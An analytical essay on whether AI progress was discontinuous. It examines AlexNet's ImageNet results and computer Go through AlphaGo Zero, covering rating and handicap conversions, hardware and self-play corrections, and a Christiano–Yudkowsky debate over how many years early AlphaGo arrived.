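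In 2014 GoogLeNet won the detection task with 43.9%, almost twice the previous winning score. Russakovsky and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from extra training data. A larger set of detection photographs added three to four points to older systems, and the main contest's photographs added one to three more. Better algorithms therefore account for at least 14 of the 21 points. The gain was large for one year, but the task was only a year old, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

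The same is true of ImageNet's localisation task, in which a program names one object and draws a box around it. The winning error was 42.5% in 2011, 34.2% for AlexNet in 2012, 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. AlexNet cut the error by 20%, compared with cuts of 13% and 15% in the next two years, so 2012 looks more like a single jump in this task than in the main contest. But with only one result before AlexNet, nobody can calculate how many years early it was.

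Neural networks had also won image-recognition contests before AlexNet. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a contest for recognising German traffic signs in 2011, then another in 2012 for tracing the boundaries of nerve cells in microscope images. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their design as "somewhat similar" to an earlier one of Cireşan's, and cite his group's work among their sources for the technique of enlarging the training set with altered images.

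Neural networks had been competitive at recognizing handwritten digits for much longer. The standard test is MNIST, a collection of small images of single digits. According to srconstantin, convolutional networks were already among the best programs in 1998, with errors of 0.7% to 0.8%. The record fell to 0.4% within five years, hardly moved in the next five, and reached 0.23% within fifteen. The ImageNet winners before 2012 showed none of this progress. Part of the jump came from applying neural networks, which had been improving on small images, to large photographs.

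### Computing power, data and algorithms

Experiments in the AlexNet paper show how much individual choices affected the top-5 error. A network with half as many filters, trained on one graphics processor, had an error 1.2 percentage points higher. Rescaling each neuron's output according to its neighbours' activity also reduced the error by 1.2 points, and letting neighbouring summary regions of the image overlap reduced it by 0.3. Averaging predictions over ten crops of each photograph reduced it by 1.3 points, and averaging the predictions of five networks reduced it by 1.8.

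These add up to nearly six points. The team measured the gains separately and on different versions of the network, so they may not add exactly. But a plainer convolutional network might have beaten the 2011 winner by only three or four points, which would have put it about half a year ahead of the old trend on the raw scale. The jump was so large partly because one entry combined many modest improvements.

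Training on more than the contest data helped only modestly. The team trained one network, with an extra layer, on the full ImageNet collection of the time, about 15 million photographs, and then adjusted it to the contest's categories. Its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a single network trained only on the contest data, which had about a twelfth as many photographs. The first million photographs had mattered far more, since earlier collections typically had only tens of thousands of images. In a later epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

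For the years after 2012 there is a more systematic estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended a data set of 124 image-recognition models and asked how much of the improvement came from computing power, data and algorithms. Their measure is the share of photographs for which a model's first guess is correct. Leaving out random error, they model it as

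accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(computing power)

D has the same form as C but uses the number of training images instead of computing power. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so a model needs both enough computing power and enough data to do well. The coefficient *b* captures improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power each year.

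Erdil and Besiroglu divide the improvement between two models among algorithms, computing power and data. They change the year, the computing power and the data one at a time and see how much the predicted accuracy rises at each step. The result depends on the order of the steps, so they average over all six orders. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner, they attribute 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to computing power, with the amount of data unchanged. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger recent model, they attribute 42% to algorithms, 44% to computing power and 15% to data.

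Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with an uncertainty range of four to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a halving time of 16 months by measuring how much computing power later networks needed to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu think 16 months is too long because matching AlexNet is an easy target. In their model, the halving time ranges from about eight months for an accuracy of 60% to less than one month for 88%.

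Their estimates help explain why the slope stayed steep after 2012. Convolutional networks could turn more computing power into lower error, and computing power and algorithms were improving quickly. Krizhevsky and colleagues had written that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". But the estimates can't show whether 2012 itself was a jump, because the analysis takes AlexNet as its starting point and assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether that rate changed.

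### The reaction of the field

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks in the 1980s, described the response in a 2013 email that Grace quotes. He wrote that the "entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned" that the team had reached 15% error when everyone else got 25%. The 15% figure is for the entry that used extra training data; on equal data, the error rates were 16.4% and 26.2%. According to LeCun, Google was also stunned and bought the company that Hinton had formed with his students.

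People at the contest were comparing AlexNet with its rivals, which helps explain why this reaction seems large for a jump of three to six years. AlexNet finished nearly ten points ahead of second place, while less than one point separated second from third. In ImageNet's own analysis, AlexNet beat the Tokyo entry on nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy kinds of picture.

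The method was also a surprise, because most vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because the reviewers thought that a system using neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Researchers who shared that view had reason to be stunned by a neural network's victory even if its score had been exactly on trend.

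In the email, LeCun called AlexNet "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited the victory to very fast code for graphics processors, a large data set and eight months of trying out settings. At the contest workshop, some researchers still doubted that the success would carry over to other tasks such as detection, or that other groups could reproduce it. The 2013 entries and R-CNN resolved both doubts within about a year.

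## Computer Go up to AlphaGo's first professional win

Researchers applied convolutional networks to the board game Go in late 2014, about two years after AlexNet. Unlike ImageNet, Go already had a long record of progress, although it was rougher than the record for chess.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround empty territory and capture each other's stones. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan (9 dan on the internet server KGS). Professionals have their own ranks, from 1 to 9 dan. Each amateur rank of difference is worth one handicap stone, so a 2 dan who plays a 5 dan starts with three extra stones on the board.

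Professional ranks are closer together than amateur ranks. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats them as a third of a stone apart, which puts a 1-dan professional at about amateur 6⅓ dan and a 9-dan professional at amateur 9 dan. It also values a handicap of *n* stones at *n* − ½. These assumptions are rough, but they put matches against very different opponents on one scale.

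### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150. That gives around 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go.

Go positions are also harder to score than chess positions. Chess programs can't search their tree to the end either, so they depend on scoring positions, and counting the pieces already gives a useful score. In Go all stones are alike, and whether a group of them will survive may become clear only dozens of moves later. Nobody wrote a good scoring function, and Silver and colleagues note that researchers believed the problem was intractable. Faster computers therefore helped much less than in chess. According to computer-go.info, extra processor power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

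### About one stone a year

The oldest regular record comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. Its winner played trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about amateur 6 dan, for prizes that rose as the handicap fell. Grace found that programs improved by a little under one stone a year in these games, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but during another period it didn't change for three years.

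Later programs played people on KGS, which ranked them. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the ranks of Zen, one of the strongest programs: 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Grace estimated that Zen improved by close to one dan a year, and found about the same rate in a list of KGS programs on Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Informal estimates going back to the 1980s also fit this rate, but David Fotland, the Go programmer who supplied some of them, warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

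KGS ranks depend on the time limit, because people blunder more when they play fast. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, forum member yoyoma estimated that programs lost about one stone when they moved from fast games to slower ones. The best program rank in fast games reached 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012, both times with a version of Zen running on several linked computers.

Matches against professionals provide another check. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. According to computer-go.info, programs beat professionals with seven and six stones in 2010 and with five in 2011, and in March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, first with five stones and then with four.

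On the site's scale, MoGo's win corresponds to a strength of about 1 kyu and Zen's to about 5½ dan. At the end of 1997, HandTalk won two of three games against trainees with an eleven-stone handicap, which corresponds to between 5 and 6 kyu. From HandTalk to Zen, programs gained ten stones in a little over fourteen years, or 0.7 a year. One stone a year is a fair average of the various records, but programs gained only 0.4 stones a year until 2008 and about 1.5 a year from 2008 to 2012.

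These matches are few, and a person who studies a program can learn to exploit it. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu who had played many practice games against HandTalk, gave it a twenty-stone handicap and won.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The faster progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006. Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes earlier progress as "a snail's pace", with the best programs about as strong as an average amateur.

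The method does not need a scoring function. From the position being judged, the program plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game is over, when counting the territory is easy. One such playout, or rollout, is very weak evidence of who is ahead. But if Black wins 600 rollouts out of 1,000, the position probably favours Black.

The program uses a tree of the moves it has considered, with a win rate for each, to choose where to run rollouts. In every simulation, it moves through the tree by picking the move with the highest total of win rate and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, runs a rollout from there, and updates the win rates of all the moves on the path. Good moves therefore get more simulations, which makes their win rates more accurate. With unlimited simulations, the program's choice of move converges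 on perfect play.

In practice the programs also needed a lot of knowledge about Go. Commenters on *Computers are very good at the game of Go* corrected the post on this point, noting that Zen used many hand-coded patterns to make its rollouts more realistic. Other programs learned from expert games which moves were worth searching.

The new method could use more computing power, which led to a forecast in Hearn's *How long until a computer beats a pro*. A MoGo programmer had said that the program won 63% of its games against a version with half the computation. Hearn took this as a gain of half a stone, so a full stone needed four times the computation, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim had thought that a game with eight stones would be hard, so at four years per stone, Hearn forecast that a supercomputer would equal Kim in 32 years.

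Hearn warned that this assumed no improvement in the algorithms, and guessed that better ones might shorten the wait by a decade. They shortened it by much more. MoGo had needed a nine-stone handicap and a supercomputer to beat a professional, and less than four years later Zen needed four stones and four PCs. Grace attributes around half of the longer-run progress in Go to hardware.

### The stall after 2012

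Progress against human players then nearly stopped. In 2013 and again in 2014, a 9-dan professional gave four stones to both Zen and Crazy Stone, the other leading program, and won one of the two games each year. In 2015 Cho Chikun gave Crazy Stone three stones and won. That November, Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, beat the Korean program DolBaram when he gave it four and five stones but lost when he gave it six. In games without a handicap, the 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

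The best KGS rank did not move either. When Zen reached 6 dan, yoyoma (2012) ran a poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, and 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years. It took nearly four years. Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

### Networks that predict moves

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to train convolutional networks on records of expert games to predict the expert's next move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, an eight-layer network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey built in 2014 beat GNU Go, a program of the older type, in 86% of games. The network played the move it predicted an expert was most likely to make, without any search.

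Such networks mostly lost to programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. Clark and Storkey's network won 12% of its games against Fuego, and another, from a team that included several future AlphaGo developers, won 11% against the somewhat stronger Pachi. The result against Pachi was still remarkable, because Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move while the network evaluated the position only once. The obvious next step was to use a network within the search.

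### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves, which narrowed its search, and a value network to estimate who would win, which made the search shallower.

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training raised the probability of moves from games it won and lowered the probability of moves from games it lost. After a day of training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using search.

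When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. So the team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. Its errors on training and new positions were then both about 0.23.

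AlphaGo put both networks into a Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the search mostly follows the network's suggestions. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the search relies mostly on the simulation results.

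At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges the new position in two ways and averages them:

V = ½ × (value network's estimate) + ½ × (result of one rollout)

The rollout uses a much simpler move predictor, which is right only 24% of the time but takes two microseconds per move instead of the policy network's three milliseconds. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The network that only imitated people worked better for the suggestions P than the one improved through self-play, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from games played by the stronger network.

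### The tournament and the Fan Hui match

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best programs it could get, with about five seconds per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games. A version distributed over many machines won all its games against other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

| Program | Elo rating | Processors | Best KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
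| AlphaGo, distributed | 3140 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2890 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | – |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 32 CPUs | 6 dan |
| Zen | 1888 | 8 CPUs | 6 dan |
| Pachi | 1298 | 16 CPUs | 2 dan |
| Fuego | 1148 | 16 CPUs | – |
| GNU Go | 431 | 1 CPU | 5 kyu |

When one side wins nearly every game, the score is a poor measure of how much stronger that side is, so DeepMind also gave AlphaGo's opponents four handicap stones. The single-machine AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

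DeepMind also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts missing. Without either network it reached only 1457, well below Crazy Stone. With the policy network and rollouts it reached 2416, and adding the value network raised that to 2890. So a policy network guiding an otherwise ordinary tree search was enough for roughly half of the single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone, and the value network added the rest. Other programmers had been working with move-predicting networks since late 2014, and might well have matched the version without the value network even if DeepMind had not been involved.

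From 5 to 9 October 2015, the distributed version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. Silver and Hassabis (2016) say in *AlphaGo* that the match took place behind closed doors in DeepMind's London office. Fan chose the time limits, and both sides agreed in advance that only the five formal games, with an hour per player plus overtime, would count. AlphaGo won all five, the first by 2½ points and the others by resignation. Fan won two of the five faster informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

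### Four or five years early, or about one

AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 Elo points on a single machine and by 1,211 in its distributed version. At DeepMind's rate of 230 points per stone, those leads equal 4.2 and 5.3 stones, or 4.2 and 5.3 years of progress at the previous rate of one stone a year. How many years early AlphaGo was depends on the date chosen for when older programs reached Crazy Stone's level.

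| Version of AlphaGo | Stones above Crazy Stone | Years early, counting from 2015 | Years early, counting from March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Distributed | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

The first calculation compares AlphaGo with the best rival program of 2015, so there is almost no elapsed time to subtract. The second starts from March 2012, when a program first held 6 dan on KGS. That was still the best rank of Crazy Stone and Zen when DeepMind tested them, so the gap in strength is the same, but 3.6 years had passed. On the old trend, programs should have gained 3.6 stones in that time, and they had gained almost none.

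AI Impacts' method does not count a catch-up after a stall as a jump, which favours the second answer. The first answer is closer to what someone following computer Go in 2015 would have felt, after years in which the best programs had barely improved. AlphaGo looks even less early against the steeper trend of 2008 to 2012. At 1.5 stones a year, a gain of 5.3 stones takes about three and a half years, so even the distributed version would have been on schedule. None of these figures account for AlphaGo's hardware.

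The conversion from Elo points to stones is uncertain too. GNU Go and Crazy Stone are ten KGS ranks and 1,498 Elo points apart, which is about 150 points per rank instead of 230. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead would be 6.4 stones on one machine and 8.1 stones in the distributed version, still below the ten-year threshold from either starting date.

The handicap games support the smaller figures. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones, which were worth three free moves because DeepMind let White keep the usual compensation for moving second. AlphaGo still won 77% of the games, which by DeepMind's conversion is worth nearly one more stone. This puts AlphaGo about four stones ahead of Crazy Stone.

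The rank of the programs that AlphaGo beat is also uncertain. DeepMind tested the versions it could obtain, which may have differed from those that played on KGS, and yoyoma guessed that they were closer to 5 dan than 6. If so, AlphaGo's lead over the programs of 2012 was one stone smaller, which would put the single-machine version slightly behind the old trend and the distributed version less than a year ahead of it.

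Games against people suggest a smaller gain than games between programs. AlphaGo won eight of its ten formal and informal games against Fan, which makes it about one stone stronger than him. That puts AlphaGo between 7 and 8 dan on computer-go.info's scale, only about two stones above Zen's level in its 2012 games against Takemiya. Ten games against one person are weak evidence, and AlphaGo's 5–0 score in the slower games is consistent with it being much stronger. But Elo gaps between programs may not carry over fully to games against people, as Hearn warned in 2009.

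### A gap in the ratings

The closest thing to a continuous series of ratings for the whole period comes from CGOS, a server on which Go programs play one another. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the server's highest rating over time and describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump on the full board in 2016, when deep learning arrived.

The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the jump on the graph includes any gains the programs made in those years. The graph can't show whether they had stalled. The time limit also changed in the meantime, from 20 minutes to 15.

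The networks produced a jump on the full board, but Yamashita found that ratings hardly rose on the small 9×9 board. This may be because tree search already worked well there, which left less for the networks to improve. In October 2009 MoGo won one of three even 9×9 games against a 9-dan professional, but on the full board that December it lost to an 8-dan professional despite receiving six handicap stones.

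### "At least a decade away"

Silver and colleagues cite three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, for the statement that a win over a professional was thought to be at least a decade away. The first two predate Monte Carlo tree search, and anyone who predicted in 2002 that it would take at least ten years was right. Only the 2014 work, an article in *Wired*, could have been wrong by much.

Extrapolating the trend gave a better forecast. In March 2012 Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a handicap worth 3½ stones. Improving at one stone a year, programs would have matched such players in September 2015, a month before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, who held a much lower professional rank. By 2014, however, programs had made little visible progress for two years, so it was reasonable to doubt that the trend would resume.

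In a list of proposed research projects quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts described recent Go programs as "particularly important" to check for a jump in Elo rating, after adjusting for hardware. But the group's completed investigation did not include Go. The group separately published *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, in which Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had passed by 1987, to that of the best players in 2017.

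## AlphaGo's later versions and the dispute over how early they came

AlphaGo kept improving quickly after it beat Fan Hui, so the size of the jump in computer Go depends heavily on which version you measure. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. That May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. In October DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games.

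### From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) uses the name AlphaGo Fan for the version that beat Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee for the one that beat Lee Sedol. The two worked in much the same way, but AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and trained them for longer. Its value network also learned from better games, played quickly by the whole program against itself rather than by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this step several times, so that each stronger program produced the training games for the next.

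AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from such a loop, starting with random moves. It has a single network, which takes in the board and produces a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result. In each position of a training game, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. The share of simulations that go to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does. Once the game is over, the result *z* is 1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

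loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm, but it began by learning from human games and kept the rollouts and handcrafted features of the older versions.

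Part of the improvement came from a network design developed for image recognition, the residual design of ResNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2015. In DeepMind's tests, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. At 230 points per handicap stone, the two changes together were worth about five stones.

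AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The table gives DeepMind's ratings, with Crazy Stone as the starting point. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

| Program | Date | Processors | Elo rating | Stones above the previous program, at 230 points each | Handicap it could give the previous program |
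|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 | 5.3 | 4 stones |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 | 2.6 | 3 stones |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 | 4.9 | 3 stones |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 | 1.4 | – |

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave the handicaps in a talk in Wuzhen, which Okun (2017) reported in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*. They put AlphaGo Master ten stones above Crazy Stone, while the ratings put it 12.7 stones above. The two estimates differ mostly on the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

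Even ten stones may be too many. Silver warned that these handicaps might not carry over to games against people. Professional players suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slack moves when it is ahead. A version given three extra stones starts ahead and may let a stronger opponent catch up. For the same reason, AlphaGo's half-point win in its first game against Ke is little indication of how close that game was. Three stones were also worth only two free moves if White kept the usual compensation for moving second, as in DeepMind's earlier handicap games.

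### Why self-play inflates ratings

The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply from one pair of players to the next. If program A has odds of ten to one against B, and B has ten to one against C, A should have a hundred to one against C. This may not be true when the programs have trained on one another's games. A new version can learn to exploit weaknesses that its predecessor has but other opponents don't. It then beats its predecessor more often than it would beat other opponents of the same strength. A rating based on those games is too high, and such errors add up over a series of versions.

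AlphaGo Lee's rating shows how large the effect can be. In March 2016 DeepMind presented a chart, based on self-play results, that rated this version at around 4,500. In the Go forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock*, Uberdude (2016) checked that rating against the match in Seoul. If Lee Sedol's rating was 3,500, even a program rated 4,000 should have won 95% of its games, and would have won the match 5–0 about three times in four. This check is weak because AlphaGo lost only one game, and Uberdude noted that the loss came from a single move far below its usual standard.

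The 2017 paper rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, about 750 points below the chart's figure. Silver and colleagues included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in that rating, because AlphaGo's ratings were otherwise "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A player rated 3,739 would be expected to win four games out of five against one rated 3,500, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

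The ratings of the two strongest versions, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had no such correction, and they depend on games against other versions of AlphaGo. Ke Jie's rating was about 3,700 in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), which would make AlphaGo Master nearly 1,200 points stronger than him. AlphaGo Master won all 63 of its games against professionals. That record is consistent with such a large gap but can't confirm it, because a program only 525 points stronger than its opponents would win 63 games in a row about one time in twenty.

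Go ratings also spread further than chess ratings because draws are rare in Go. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on DeepMind's game programs, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human Go players, and AlphaZero less than 700 points above the best human chess players. It attributes the difference to how often strong chess players draw. A thousand Elo points therefore don't represent the same achievement in the two games, and it is fairer to compare gains in years of earlier progress.

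### How many Elo points the hardware was worth

Older Go programs gained around 100 Elo points each time their computing power doubled. Grace took this figure from a 2008 experiment in which MoGo and a weaker program, FatMan, played at a series of levels, each with twice the computation of the one below. A sixfold increase in computation added about 260 points in the middle of the range. The gains shrank at higher levels, as they did in an experiment with Pachi. Pachi also gained less when its computation was spread over several machines than when it ran on one.

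AlphaGo's gains from added hardware also diminished. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues tested the single-machine version with different numbers of graphics processors. Its Elo rating was 2181 with one, 2738 with two, 2850 with four and 2890 with eight, so successive doublings added 557, 112 and 40 points. The distributed version had 22 times as many graphics processors and 25 times as many CPUs, and it was rated 250 points higher, or about 55 points per doubling. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), srconstantin concluded from DeepMind's data that exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in Elo, or less.

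Part of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone came from hardware. Using the single-machine version instead of the distributed one reduces the lead by 250 points, or 1.1 stones. A correction more generous to Crazy Stone would give it as many CPUs as distributed AlphaGo had, 1,202 instead of 32. That is a little over five doublings, worth at most about 520 points at the older programs' rate of gain per doubling. AlphaGo's lead would then fall from about 1,210 points to 690, or three stones.

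Neither correction fully accounts for the graphics processors. With only one, AlphaGo was just 252 points above Crazy Stone. But Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on graphics processors, and AlphaGo's method was better partly because it could use them to play better. Subtracting everything AlphaGo gained from them would remove some of the progress the comparison is meant to measure.

The later versions used less hardware during play than AlphaGo Lee, so that hardware can't explain why they were stronger. Silver said in Wuzhen that AlphaGo Master needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the processors' power ratings falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for the next two versions.

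Corrections for the hardware used during play leave out the computing power used in training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two programs, or roughly tenfold a year. The omission doesn't matter for judging how early a given strength of play arrived, but it does for judging how much of the progress came from better ideas.

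### A decade ahead, or near the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to advance abruptly at some point. In January 2016 he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui put computer Go at least a decade ahead of its trend. He also took the win as evidence against the view that progress always follows a smooth curve. He took the figure of a decade from DeepMind's paper, which reported what people had expected rather than the trend. Measured against a trend of one stone a year, AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was about one to five years early.

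In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more continuous progress, worked through the numbers in a discussion that he, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript. They began with chess. Yudkowsky guessed that the rate of progress had risen a bit with Deep Blue, levelled off, and jumped again with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano answered with the SSDF ratings, which show no such rise at Deep Blue, and then turned to Go.

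The best programs of 2012 were at about amateur 4 or 5 dan, and AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later. Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play, which left three or four stones in four years, roughly the old trend. He added that AlphaGo Fan was already within one or two stones of the best human players, so reaching their level did not require a large jump either. He thought it was weak evidence that DeepMind could find an expert who had made a bad forecast.

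Christiano then said that this understated the jump, because AlphaGo Fan was a prototype that was still improving rapidly. He preferred to measure the finished system, AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero). He put it about eight stones above AlphaGo Fan and seven to ten stones ahead of trend. After subtracting three stones for computing power, he suggested that it was six years ahead of schedule. He thought DeepMind's ratings probably overstated the margin a little, but he still granted a lead of about five years over the nearest competition.

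Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He argued that Elo was the obvious choice and that somebody looking back might have tried different metrics until they found one that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks were as close together in Elo as they were in stones. He was also surprised by the eight stones of progress beyond AlphaGo Fan. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

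Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, the difference that one handicap stone makes between amateurs. The figures therefore didn't depend on how many stones one program could actually give another. He also said the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen its units with hindsight. (Grace's paper, which he had cited for the trend, is from December 2013.) Yudkowsky accepted the definition.

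Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo, and the jump grew. He took the old rate of progress to be about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the programs of 2012 to be about 3,200 points:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for hardware used during play and some more for the effect of self-play on the ratings, which brought the estimate to seven to nine years. In a later addition to the transcript, he said his overall best guess was probably ten years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He gave no separate calculation for the ten, but said he had also understated how much of the gap lay between the old programs and Lee Sedol's level.

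### Checking the calculation

The 3,200 points are the difference between AlphaGo Zero's rating and Crazy Stone's. DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, but subtracting five years is still reasonable because programs had already reached that version's KGS rank in March 2012. Someone who counts from October 2015 should subtract only two years.

The table shows how the result depends on this choice and on the earlier rate of progress, with no deduction for hardware. The handicap row adds Silver's ten stones to the 1.4 stones that the ratings imply for AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master.

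| How the gap and the old trend are measured | Years of progress | Years early, counting from March 2012 | Years early, counting from October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, at 200 points a year | 16.3 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Ratings, at 230 points (one stone) a year | 14.2 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Handicaps, at one stone a year | 11.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Ratings, at 1.5 stones a year, the pace of 2008–2012 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 7.4 |

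A decade is therefore within the range, but towards the upper end when counting from 2012, especially after a deduction for self-play. AI Impacts' method supports counting from 2012. After Christiano's two-year deduction for hardware, every figure in that column is below ten years.

No single version was ten years early either. Starting from AlphaGo Fan, the trend of one stone a year would have reached AlphaGo Lee's rating 2.2 years later than AlphaGo Lee did. AlphaGo Master gained a further 4.0 years on the trend, and AlphaGo Zero a further 0.6. So most of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the old trend built up in several steps during the two years after the Fan Hui match. This looks more like a short period of very fast progress than one leap, although all of it took place inside one company.

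Yudkowsky's worry about stones is justified for human ranks, even if it doesn't affect Christiano's calculation. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional is only three stones above an amateur 6 dan, which was Crazy Stone's rank. If Lee Sedol's rating was 3,500, he was 1,571 points above Crazy Stone, or 6.8 stones at DeepMind's rate. Programs took four years, from March 2012 to March 2016, to get from 6 dan to beating him. That is slightly slower than the old trend if the gap is measured by rank, but almost three years faster if it is measured by rating.

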